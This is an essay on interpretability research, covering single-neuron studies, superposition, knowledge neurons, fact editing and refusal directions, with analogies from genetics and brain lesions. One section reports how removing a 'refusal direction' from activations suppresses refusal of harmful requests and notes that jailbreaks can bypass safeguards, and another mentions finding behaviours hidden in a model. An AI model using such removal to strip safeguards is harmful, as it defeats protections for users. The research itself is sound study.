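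### Goodfire's study of a language model

On 10 November Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published a technical companion. Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it stands to gain if people believe that networks are readable. This is a reason to seek independent confirmation, though it does not make the results wrong.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few experts. The team named three results that would have counted against reading single neurons: the neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, they might respond strongly to too wide a range of inputs for any short description, or the descriptions might be too vague to predict anything.

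In the first test, they ablated the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations each time the model ran. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. If a model typically gave the correct token a probability of 13.5%, this rise would lower that probability to about 12.8%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its strongest activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of its range.

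The team next traced what drives each neuron and how its output affects later neurons, then sorted its activations into modes by these connections. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A second model used the descriptions in three ways:

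- It predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- It estimated the neuron's activation at each token. When the team ablated a neuron and put these estimates in its place, they undid 73% of the damage that it was possible to undo. This figure covers strong activations only.
- It wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

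The 73% is more informative than the 95%. Almost any passage about Colorado differs from random text, so a description could pass a test against random text without distinguishing Colorado from Utah. High accuracy can also mislead when a neuron rarely fires strongly. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of every 1,000, and its description gives the right answer for 95% of the passages that excite it and 95% of those that don't. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, the description would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 that excite the neuron, but also wrongly pick out 4,995 others. A test that replaces the neuron's activity with estimates is harder to pass by luck, because the estimates have to serve the neuron's function inside the model.

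Tigges and colleagues also used random-direction baselines, which are the right comparison for the claim that neurons are natural units. A random direction combines the activations of many neurons in arbitrary proportions, so training has given it no special role. If its activations also fell neatly into one or two modes, the neatness would come from the sorting method and would not be a reason to prefer neurons. The 95% and 73% scores are for neurons alone, so they cannot settle the claim without a similar baseline. The high scores of Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs illustrate the risk of interpreting scores without one.

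The companion study is more cautious than the essay's title. It accepts that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic" and claims only that a neuron's important activations serve a few functions. It also acknowledges that whether a neuron has one meaning can depend on what counts as a single concept, a difficulty Plaut and McClelland also raised about grandmother cells.

### What neurons write

A second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), came from outside Goodfire and examined three standard objections to studying neurons. Jasmine Shone did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Lisa Dunlap is at Anthropic, whose researchers had done much to popularise SAEs.

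Shone and Dunlap asked what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire, as Lehky and Sejnowski had done with their apparent bar detectors. Each layer of a transformer reads and adds to a list of numbers called the residual stream. A neuron always adds the same vector to this list, multiplied by its activation. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these vectors with a tool called the J-lens and checked their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

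The first objection is that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases it adds the word "John", which an automatic description of what excites the neuron does not mention. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

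This figure measures something narrower than whether neurons are polysemantic. The "John" neuron counts as adding one concept, although a researcher who looked only at its inputs would find them unrelated. Knowing the neuron's output may be more useful for tracing how a model produces an answer. But anyone using the neuron to detect password cracking would still get false alarms from Bible study.

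The second objection is that a model represents the same concept differently in different layers, which would make neurons in separate layers hard to compare. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The third objection is that models spread each fact over many neurons. They agreed that a researcher usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented related concepts, so a researcher could still follow how the model recalled the fact.

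*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tested neurons in safety work. Neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model. These results are useful whether or not every neuron has a single meaning, because each task needs only a few good neurons.

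### Objections

The essay drew far more enthusiasm than the evidence justified. Within a day, a researcher at OpenAI had called it an important moment in the history of science, before Goodfire had published the technical study of language models.

*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article on the reaction to the essay, reports three objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much. The International Business Times described his complaint more sharply, reporting that he thought the essay stretched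 the word "readable" too far.

The November studies partly answer Potts, because they tested specific predictions. They do not answer Hilton, but his figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be true. A person could know what every word in a legal code means without understanding how the laws work together. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

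The most detailed reply appeared on 28 November on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), researchers who write as inneratom-ai repeated Goodfire's first test on 23 open models. They allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons rose in every family of ordinary, or dense, models, which do not divide their neurons among experts:

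| Family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 100 times | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 23 times | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 7 times | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 4 times | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

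Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma model had a perfect description, a full account of one token would require combining 286,000 descriptions. Many explanations need far less detail, but with numbers this large, a small percentage can be misleading.

The same researchers found Goodfire's test less impressive when they counted every active neuron. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has one shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. If that expert's neurons are included, the Goodfire procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. A better ranking would need 12%, which is still a small share.

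Another objection is that neurons inside an expert can look selective because the router sends that expert a selected group of tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the researchers grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The router's sorting therefore explains much of the apparent selectivity in those two models. The researchers had not run this check on the model Goodfire used, and they warn that its router depends much less on what the token is.

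Another LessWrong writer, testingthewaters (2026), recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that researchers took up this kind of work to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, including in situations unlike the training data. The 2.9% rise is an average over many tokens, so it could barely change even if a rare behaviour that depended on weak activations disappeared.

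### Where superposition may survive

*Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, demonstrated superposition directly in small artificial networks. The researchers knew which features they had put into the data, so they could see that the networks stored more features than they had neurons, and they mapped the conditions under which this happens. They thought superposition might also occur in practice but were unsure how much of their result would carry over to real networks. Nobody has shown that superposition does not exist, and Cammarata's criticism does not affect the 2022 results. He disputes the examples from real image models that made superposition seem to describe networks in general.

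Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two sides. Linsefors thinks that a typical transformer near full capacity compresses features in this way in its residual stream but not in its neurons. Compression is much more necessary in the residual stream. For example, if a model has 30 layers of 10,000 neurons and a residual stream of 4,000 numbers, 300,000 neurons all write to the same 4,000 places.

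Overlapping features also interfere with each other. Linsefors argues that a network with superposition everywhere would be too noisy, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. The fourth reason is that a Goodfire method for dividing a network's parameters into working parts found fewer active parts in these layers than there are neurons. Superposition in the neurons would lead one to expect more active parts than neurons.

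This position fits most of the evidence. Shone and Dunlap's neurons could each add one clear concept to the residual stream even if the stream itself were crowded. A crowded stream would still be a serious problem for researchers, who need to know how neurons affect each other as well as what each one does. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that when many parts of a network communicate through a narrow channel, some will appear to have strong connections although they never interact on real text. The three Anthropic researchers still take superposition as their starting point, and in August 2026 they were studying these false connections in a one-layer transformer.

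### Controls for the new claim

The failures of the older tools do not prove the new conclusion right. Those tools may have failed to explain a neuron because they were poor tools. But a very capable AI agent may be able to find a theme in almost any set of passages, so its success can also reflect the tool. The 1.7% figure from 2023 and the 90% figure from 2026 came from different models as well as different methods, and nobody can tell from the two figures alone how much of the change is due to each.

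Recursive generalization is especially open to this worry. Gao's report illustrates it with a neuron that spreads from yellow rapeseed flowers to other yellow things, then to dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. With enough such steps, a person could connect almost any two objects. A simple control would be to mix pairs of jobs from single neurons with pairs from two different neurons, then ask judges who do not know which is which whether the jobs in each pair are related. If the judges found a link in 90% of the real pairs, that would be almost no evidence if they also found one in 85% of the mixed pairs, but it would give Cammarata a strong case if they found one in only 10%.

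Researchers can also test the idea during training. If a neuron's response to "do it yourself" grew out of its response to "diy", the response to "diy" should appear first. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow during training and that the pattern has held everywhere he has looked. A stronger test would be to predict a neuron's next offshoot from an early copy of the model before looking at later copies, because someone who has already seen the whole sequence can always find a story to fit it.

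Researchers should also run the describing agents on a network with random weights. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that several other popular methods, like SAEs, can produce plausible explanations of such networks. They should compare how well the descriptions of trained and random neurons perform, particularly at replacing a neuron's activity and at telling apart passages on closely related subjects. inneratom-ai plan to test the 90% figure next with their own labelling study.

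## One gene for one trait, one component for one function

A researcher who describes an artificial neuron correctly may still be wrong to assume that it performs its function alone. Many geneticists made a similar mistake after 1900. They came to believe that each visible trait depends on one inherited factor, because the traits they knew best behaved that way.

### Mendel's peas and the unit character

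Gregor Mendel, a friar in Moravia, published his experiments on peas in 1866, and biologists rediscovered them in 1900. When he crossed purple-flowered peas with white-flowered ones, all the offspring had purple flowers. When he let these hybrids fertilise themselves, about a quarter of the next generation had white flowers. Mendel proposed that each plant has two copies of a factor for flower colour and passes on one at random. A plant has white flowers only if both the pollen and the egg carry a white copy, and for the hybrids' offspring the chance of this is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

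Mendel's ratios were sound, but he chose seven traits that were easy to sort into two classes. *Hunting for Genes Underlying Emotionality in the Laboratory Rat* suggests that the science of heredity might have arrived decades later if he had chosen traits that vary continuously.

Geneticists called traits like flower colour "unit characters". The historian Marga Vicedo points out that this term left it unclear whether they meant the visible trait or the hidden factor in the germ cells. This ambiguity made it easy to assume that any trait with a single name had a single factor behind it.

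### Love of the sea and feeble-mindedness

Charles Davenport ran the Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, which collected American family histories. Eugenicists wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children. Davenport taught that brown eyes are dominant over blue, so two blue-eyed parents should have only blue-eyed children. However, a colour plate in his book *Heredity in Relation to Eugenics* shows six eye colours, and in the caption he attributed the shades of brown to "various dilutions" of pigment. His rule often works because one small region of the genome has a large effect on whether eyes are blue or brown. But many other genes affect eye colour, and blue-eyed parents sometimes have a brown-eyed child.

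Davenport went much further with behaviour. In *Naval officers*, Davenport and Scudder (1919) studied officers' families for inherited traits that led men to the navy. Davenport decided that one of these was "thalassophilia", or love of the sea, and that it depended on a single recessive factor on the X chromosome. Such traits appear more often in men because they have only one X chromosome. DNALC's *Mendelian genetics cannot fully explain human health and behavior*, from the teaching centre of the laboratory at Cold Spring Harbor, gives two simpler explanations. Women could travel on ships only as passengers, and many of the men had grown up around boats. Admiral David Farragut, for example, was the adopted son of a naval commander. These circumstances would have produced the same family tree as an inherited love of the sea.

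The psychologist Henry Goddard (1912), in *The Kallikak Family*, made a similar argument about "feeble-mindedness", roughly what doctors now call intellectual disability. He traced the relatives of a young woman at the New Jersey institution where he worked, and described two lines of descent from one soldier of the American Revolution, one through his wife and the other through a woman he had met in a tavern. Goddard classed 143 of the tavern woman's 480 descendants as feeble-minded and 46 as normal, and was unsure about the rest.

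Dennert's encyclopaedia entry on the book explains that Goddard saw feeble-mindedness as the source of alcoholism, crime, prostitution and sexual promiscuity. With so broad a definition, an investigator could find cases in almost any poor family. Goddard's assistants judged some people on a short visit and judged the dead by what neighbours remembered. The two family lines also differed in wealth and schooling, which parents pass on to their children independently of genes. DNALC's *Thalassophilia pedigree* explains that eugenicists commonly defined traits loosely and were too quick to fit their data to simple Mendelian patterns. Goddard later rejected the book's methods and conclusions.

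By then such studies had influenced the law. In *Model Heredity*, Haney traces American eugenics policy to the Eugenics Record Office, where Davenport promoted the research and his colleague Harry Laughlin turned it into proposals. Laughlin wrote a model law for compulsory sterilisation. Virginia passed a version in 1924, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1927. Over the following decades, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws.

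### Wheat grains and hooded rats

Evidence against the simple theory was available before Goddard published. Around 1909 the Swedish plant breeder Herman Nilsson-Ehle crossed red-grained wheat with white-grained wheat. In the second generation, some crosses gave three red grains for each white one, as Mendel would have predicted. Others gave about 15 to 1, and one kind gave about 63 to 1.

Nilsson-Ehle explained these ratios with two or three equivalent genes. A single red copy of any of them is enough to colour the grain, so a grain is white only if it has two white copies of every gene. With three genes, the chance of this is 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 64. A breeder with a small sample could easily miss the white grains:

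| Genes involved | Share of white grains | Chance that a sample of 60 has none |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 4 | About 3 in 100 million |
| Two | 1 in 16 | 2% |
| Three | 1 in 64 | 39% |

With three genes, the chance that a sample of 60 grains contains no white ones is (63/64)⁶⁰, or about 39%. A breeder who saw only red grains might decide that the white factor had disappeared, or that grain colour did not follow Mendel's rules. A sample needs about 190 grains to have a 95% chance of including a white one.

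Nilsson-Ehle could also test his explanation by growing another generation from the red grains. If three genes are involved, 37 of every 64 grains should produce only red descendants, 8 should give the 63 to 1 ratio again, 12 should give 15 to 1, and 6 should give 3 to 1. The remaining grain is white. He found families of each kind, and a single gene could not have produced them all.

The American geneticist William Castle made a different mistake about unit characters. He worked with hooded rats. *Origins of Albino and Hooded Rats* describes them as coloured only on the head and shoulders and in a stripe along the back. The hooded pattern follows Mendel's ratios in crosses, so Castle took it to depend on one factor. *Piebald rats and selection* reports that Castle and Phillips bred the darkest hooded rats with each other for more than a dozen generations, and did the same with the palest.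 One line became almost entirely dark on top and the other almost white. Castle concluded that selection had changed the hooded factor itself.

Other geneticists thought the factor had stayed the same while selection accumulated other genes that made the hood larger or smaller. Both explanations predict that the two lines will keep drifting apart, so breeding more rats within them could not settle the question. Castle settled it by repeatedly crossing the selected rats with wild ones, an experiment he reports in *Studies of Heredity in Rabbits, Rats, and Mice*. These crosses replaced most of each line's other genes but kept the hooded factor. If the factor had changed, its new effect should have survived. Instead, the hooded descendants of the two lines became much more alike, and in 1919 Castle conceded that his critics were right.

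*Modifier Genes and the Plasticity of Genetic Networks in Mice* calls this and two similar puzzles in fruit flies the last serious challenge to the theory of the gene. Davenport had inferred a single factor from a trait with a single name. When Castle saw a trait vary, he inferred that the one factor behind it was varying. Vicedo attributes part of Castle's confusion to the term "unit character", which made it hard to distinguish the pattern on the rat from the gene.

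In 1918 the British statistician Ronald Fisher showed that many Mendelian factors can combine to produce continuous variation. Suppose a person has 200 gene copies that affect height, and each adds either 1 centimetre or nothing, with equal chance. The total will average 100 centimetres, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 1/4), or about 7 centimetres. A graph of many people's totals would form a smooth bell curve, even though each copy follows Mendel's rules. Fisher also calculated how similar relatives should be if traits were inherited this way, and his results agreed with measurements that some biologists had thought incompatible with Mendel.

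### One gene, one enzyme

In the 1940s, geneticists made a narrower one-to-one claim about what a gene does inside the cell. George Beadle and Edward Tatum exposed the bread mould *Neurospora* to X-rays and grew its offspring on a rich medium. They then moved each strain to a minimal medium, on which normal mould can make almost everything it needs. If a strain stopped growing, they added one nutrient at a time to find out what it could no longer make. Rockefeller University's *Twenty-four visits to Stockholm* recounts that the 299th strain grew only with an added B vitamin. When Beadle and Tatum crossed it with normal mould, the defect passed to the offspring as a single mutated gene would.

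They published the result in 1941. Horowitz, who took part in the later research, writes in *Fifty Years Ago* that geneticists could now produce such mutants at will instead of waiting for rare cases. More mutants followed, each apparently unable to carry out one chemical reaction. Reactions in cells depend on enzymes, proteins that speed them up. The principle that each gene controls one enzyme became known as "one gene, one enzyme".

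In *Biochemical Genetics of Neurospora*, Tatum and Beadle (1945) wrote cautiously that their results were "consistent with" a one-to-one relation, and they listed a few mutants with more complex needs. But Beadle had been confident from the start. In a recollection that Science 2.0 quotes, he says there was "no doubt in our minds that we would find the mutants we ...".

In 1946 the physicist and biologist Max Delbrück objected that their method could find only the mutants that fitted the theory. Suppose a gene had three functions, and nutrients in the medium could make up for the loss of only one. A mould strain without that gene would die before anyone could study it. The surviving strains would mostly have simple defects, whether or not most genes had a single function.

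Norman Horowitz and Urs Leupold tested this with mutants that grow normally at a low temperature but lose a gene's function at a higher one. They could keep such a strain alive whatever the gene did, then warm it and see whether nutrients rescued it. If most genes had several functions, nutrients should usually have failed to rescue the strains. They rescued enough of them for Horowitz and Leupold to conclude that most genes have one main function.

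Their test may also have missed some genes. *Irreparable mutants in Neurospora* compares it with a method that Atwood and Mukai used, in which a healthy nucleus in the same cell keeps a damaged one alive. That method gave a much higher estimate of the share of mutations that no nutrient can repair. Atwood and Mukai suggested that some essential genes never produce temperature-sensitive mutants. This would explain the whole gap only if about 85% of the mould's genes were of this kind.

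Biologists later corrected the principle for other reasons. Some proteins consist of several chains specified by different genes. Haemoglobin has two kinds of chain from two kinds of gene, so biologists changed the rule to "one gene, one polypeptide", a polypeptide being a single chain. In 1977 they discovered splicing, in which a cell cuts pieces out of a gene's RNA copy and joins the rest. By joining different pieces, a cell can make several proteins from one gene. Other genes make RNA that is never translated into protein.

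"One gene, one enzyme" was still a good approximation. Biochemists could use it to decide what to look for when a mutant failed to grow, and it remains roughly true of many genes for enzymes. Davenport's genetic explanation for love of the sea had no such use, because he had never shown that love of the sea was a single trait or that it depended on genes.

### Twelve thousand variants for height

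Modern studies of height support Fisher's picture. *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* reports that genetic differences account for about 80% of the variation in height within a population. The first three studies to search the whole genome for places linked to height used more than 50,000 samples in total and found 54, which together explained about 5% of the variation. Most were in or near genes that nobody had connected with height, so candidate-gene studies, which test only a few likely genes, would have missed them.

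*A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) combined data from 5.4 million people. It found 12,111 independent variants, according to *Estimating the Number of Polygenic Diseases*. These account for nearly all of the heritability from common variants in people of European ancestry, but the map is only 10–20% complete for other ancestries.

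Geneticists disagree about why so many genes affect a single trait. In 2017 Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard proposed an "omnigenic" model, in which a fairly small set of core genes affects a trait directly, but nearly every gene active in the relevant tissue affects the core genes a little. Naomi Wray and other critics replied that a common disease may have no core set of genes, because patients can develop it through different combinations of variants.

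Some conditions do depend mainly on one gene, such as cystic fibrosis, Huntington's disease and sickle-cell disease, although other genes can affect how severe they are. A change to one gene can also have a large effect on a trait that normally depends on thousands, such as height. A mutation in the gene FGFR3 causes achondroplasia, the most common form of dwarfism, but the gene explains very little of why most people are taller or shorter than their neighbours.

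### Knowledge neurons

Some interpretability researchers have claimed that a language model stores a fact in a few neurons. The best-known version of this claim comes from Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021). In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, they studied how BERT fills the gap in sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is __". They examined 36,864 neurons, gradually raising each one's activation from zero to its normal value and adding up the effect on the probability of the right answer. Then they kept the neurons that scored highly for many wordings of the same fact.

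"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" reported an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact in BERT. However, its method adjusted the cut-off for each type of fact until the average fell between two and five. Like Beadle and Tatum's first method, this search could return only results of the expected kind, so the small number is not evidence that BERT stores a fact in a few places.

Their ablation results are better evidence. Setting the knowledge neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, compared with 1.5% for neurons chosen only for their high activations. If BERT had given "Dublin" a probability of 60%, a 29% reduction would lower it to about 43%. The neurons clearly contribute to the answer, but most of its probability remains without them.

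Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar instead of facts. They found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those", as localised as any fact. Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also affected "scattered", which is not plural but appears more often with plural nouns. These edits changed the model's choice between the right and wrong word in at most 5.2% of cases. They concluded that such neurons store patterns of word use, and that the knowledge-neuron theory is "at best, an oversimplification".

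*Darkness Visible* (2026) repeated the search on 20 prompts in one layer of a language model. If the neurons stored particular facts, prompts about Paris and Jupiter should have turned up different neurons. Instead, eight neurons each appeared for 16 to 19 of the 20 prompts. Ablating the 20 top-scoring neurons for a prompt should also have lowered the probability of the right answer, but it raised it by 8 percentage points on average. The test covered few prompts, and Dai and colleagues had found almost no overlap between the neurons for different types of fact in BERT. But the test shows that the search can pick out neurons that influence many answers without storing any of them.

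### Finding a fact and changing it

To support a claim about where a model stores a fact, researchers often edit that location and take a change in the model's answer as evidence that the fact was there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters.

They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added random noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", until the model could no longer answer "Seattle". Then they restored the normal activations around one layer and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. Separately, they used the editing method ROME to rewrite weights in one layer so that the model would give a false answer.

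If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, edits should work best at the layers with strong tracing effects. At layer 6, where researchers usually make these edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Across all edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

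ROME's high success rate partly explains this. Its average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But the team also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, while editing shows where someone can override it. Similarly, the mutation behind achondroplasia can override thousands of other influences on height.

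Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined a case in which the evidence from editing looked much stronger. Earlier researchers had used probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads that seemed to represent truthfulness. Simple edits to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while the same kind of edit to random heads did much less. Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. With these edits, random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and both did about as well as retraining all the heads. When they edited single heads picked at random, five of the 24 they tried each matched the full retraining.

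The control in the first comparison was weaker than it seemed, because the simple edit suited the chosen heads better than the random ones. Researchers therefore need to give the alternatives an equal chance to work. The result also does not show that truthfulness is spread evenly over the model, because training can give part of the model an influence it did not have before.

More recent evidence suggests that a model has several ways to recall the same fact. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied 2,000 prompts in each of two models with 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they looked for a minimal set of layers that had to process a name such as "Angela Merkel" before the model could give her mother tongue. Most facts needed several layers, and some sets skipped layers in between. In more than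 80% of cases, they also found a second set that worked.

They think this explains the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found, since an edit may succeed at any stage the recall must pass through. It also fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But Hochman and colleagues could reach the second route only by intervening, and they do not know whether the model ever uses it in normal operation.

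### The refusal direction

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that chat models' learned refusal of harmful requests depends on a single direction in a model's activations. Researchers find such a direction by averaging the activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones, then subtracting one average from the other. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), removing the direction suppressed refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones.

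Removing a direction *r* of length 1 from an activation *x* gives *x* − (*x* · *r*)*r*. For example, if *r* = (0.6, 0.8) and *x* = (2, 1), the amount of *x* along *r* is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the new activation is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). This has nothing left along *r*, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

Success in both adding and removing the direction is stronger evidence than success in only one, but it does not rule out other directions that would also work. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for sets of directions that all control refusal. In every model tested, it found cones with up to five dimensions, meaning a researcher could combine up to five perpendicular directions in any positive proportions and still control refusal. According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. Some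 jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) stopped the model from refusing even though it still represented the request as harmful.

The original claim also concerned only one reason to refuse. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, of questions with missing information and of tasks the model cannot do. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, the directions for different kinds typically had cosine similarities of 0.4–0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more of both harmful and harmless requests. Which direction was added mainly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or by asking for more information.

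The overlap between directions may explain part of this. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, a push of 10 along one is also a push of 5 along the other. Removing a direction revealed more of the differences. Without the safety direction, most safety refusals stopped, but the models still refused about 30–50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) used matched prompts and similarly found that refusals from lack of knowledge and refusals on safety grounds shared a main direction but also differed in other ways.

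In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, even the narrow claim about harmful requests fails. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested three candidate directions on requests not used to find them. Removing the direction found at the end of the prompt reversed 4% of refusals, and removing the one found at the end of the model's written reasoning reversed none. Removing a third direction, averaged over the reasoning, eliminated 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent, so someone who counted refusals without reading the replies would have mistaken the result for a success.

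### When one component is enough

A one-component account is a good approximation if changing that component changes the behaviour in all the cases the claim covers, while equally well-chosen changes to other components do not. Removing the component should also leave little of the behaviour. The gene behind cystic fibrosis comes close to this standard, but no gene that affects ordinary height does.

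In some small models, the refusal direction comes close to being one component for one function, if the claim is narrow. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that one direction controls how a reply begins. Adding it made two of the three models open with a refusal every time. In one of the models, a supposed direction for correct answers failed all of a similar set of tests. That failure makes the refusal result more convincing because it shows that the tests could give a negative result.

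The best recent case for one neuron having one function concerns people and places rather than individual facts. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B for "entity cells", neurons that responded strongly and consistently to one of 200 well-known names in many different sentences. One neuron responded to Barack Obama even when they misspelled his name. When they multiplied its activation by −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. They found a similarly specific effect for 131 of the 200 names.

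They then replaced the person's name in each question with "X" and activated that person's neuron. The right answer was among the model's five most likely next words in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% when they activated a neuron for someone else. In this model, activating one neuron can be enough to recall many facts about a person, although the facts may be stored elsewhere.

The 63.3% figure is favourable because it covers only names that had passed the earlier test and questions the model could already answer, and because the team chose the strength of the activation separately for each name. Multiplying by −3 does not show that the model needs the neuron, because it pushes the model away from Obama instead of just removing the neuron's contribution, as ablation would. In the six other models they tested, Yona and colleagues found candidate neurons in similar places but weaker evidence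 that those neurons affect recall.

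## Inferring what a part does by removing it

Much of the evidence about knowledge neurons and refusal directions came from removing something from a model and seeing what it could no longer do. Physicians and physiologists have long inferred in the same way that a part is responsible for whatever ability disappears with it.

This inference can fail in three ways. Removing a part may damage other parts, and that damage may cause the loss. Other parts may compensate for the missing one, making it look useless even though it normally does the work. An ability may also depend on a part that does not perform it, just as unplugging a radio silences it even though the power cord does not receive the broadcast.

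### Broca's patients

In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined Leborgne, a 51-year-old man who answered every question with the syllable "tan". Leborgne died a few days later, and Broca found damage on the surface of the left frontal lobe, where he had expected it. Within months he found damage in about the same place in the brain of Lelong, an 84-year-old who could say only five words after a stroke. Broca concluded that speech seems to require this region, part of which neuroscientists now call Broca's area.

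Broca preserved both brains in alcohol for a Paris museum instead of slicing them, so he could see the damaged surface but not how deep the damage went. Leborgne had lost other abilities over the years, and speech loss was his most persistent problem. Broca assumed that the worst damage he could see was also the oldest, and therefore had caused the speech loss.

For *Paul Broca's historic cases* (2007), Dronkers, Plaisant and colleagues scanned the two preserved brains with MRI. Leborgne's left hemisphere was in places only half as wide as his right. The disease had destroyed the insula, a region folded beneath the surface, and the whole length of the superior longitudinal fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that connects the front and back of the brain. Lelong had much less damage, and only the rear part of what is now called Broca's area was affected, but he too had damage in that bundle.

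Both men therefore had damage at the surface and in the fibres below, and their cases cannot show which of these took away their speech. People with damage confined to Broca's area tend to be mute or to distort their speech for a few weeks and then recover, so the lasting loss in Broca's patients probably required the deeper damage as well. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* reaches a similar view by comparing Leborgne's damage with a map of the connections in 129 healthy brains.

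*Broca's aphasiacs* (2009) argues that the scans partly vindicate Broca, and Dronkers and colleagues think Broca's area does help to control the movements of speech. But he made a claim about that area when his evidence only supported one about the larger damaged region that included it.

### Silencing an area for an hour or for good

Physiologists who work with animals can choose which part of the brain to damage. They can also inject a drug that silences nerve cells for a few hours. Many have preferred this method because it gives the brain little time to adapt. But even a small, well-placed injection can disturb regions the drug doesn't reach.

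For *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, usually 700 milliseconds apart. The rats performed badly when the team silenced a small part of the motor cortex with the drug muscimol, but rats with much larger permanent damage there performed normally when tested 5–10 days later. The first result alone would normally count as good evidence that the motor cortex produces the movement.

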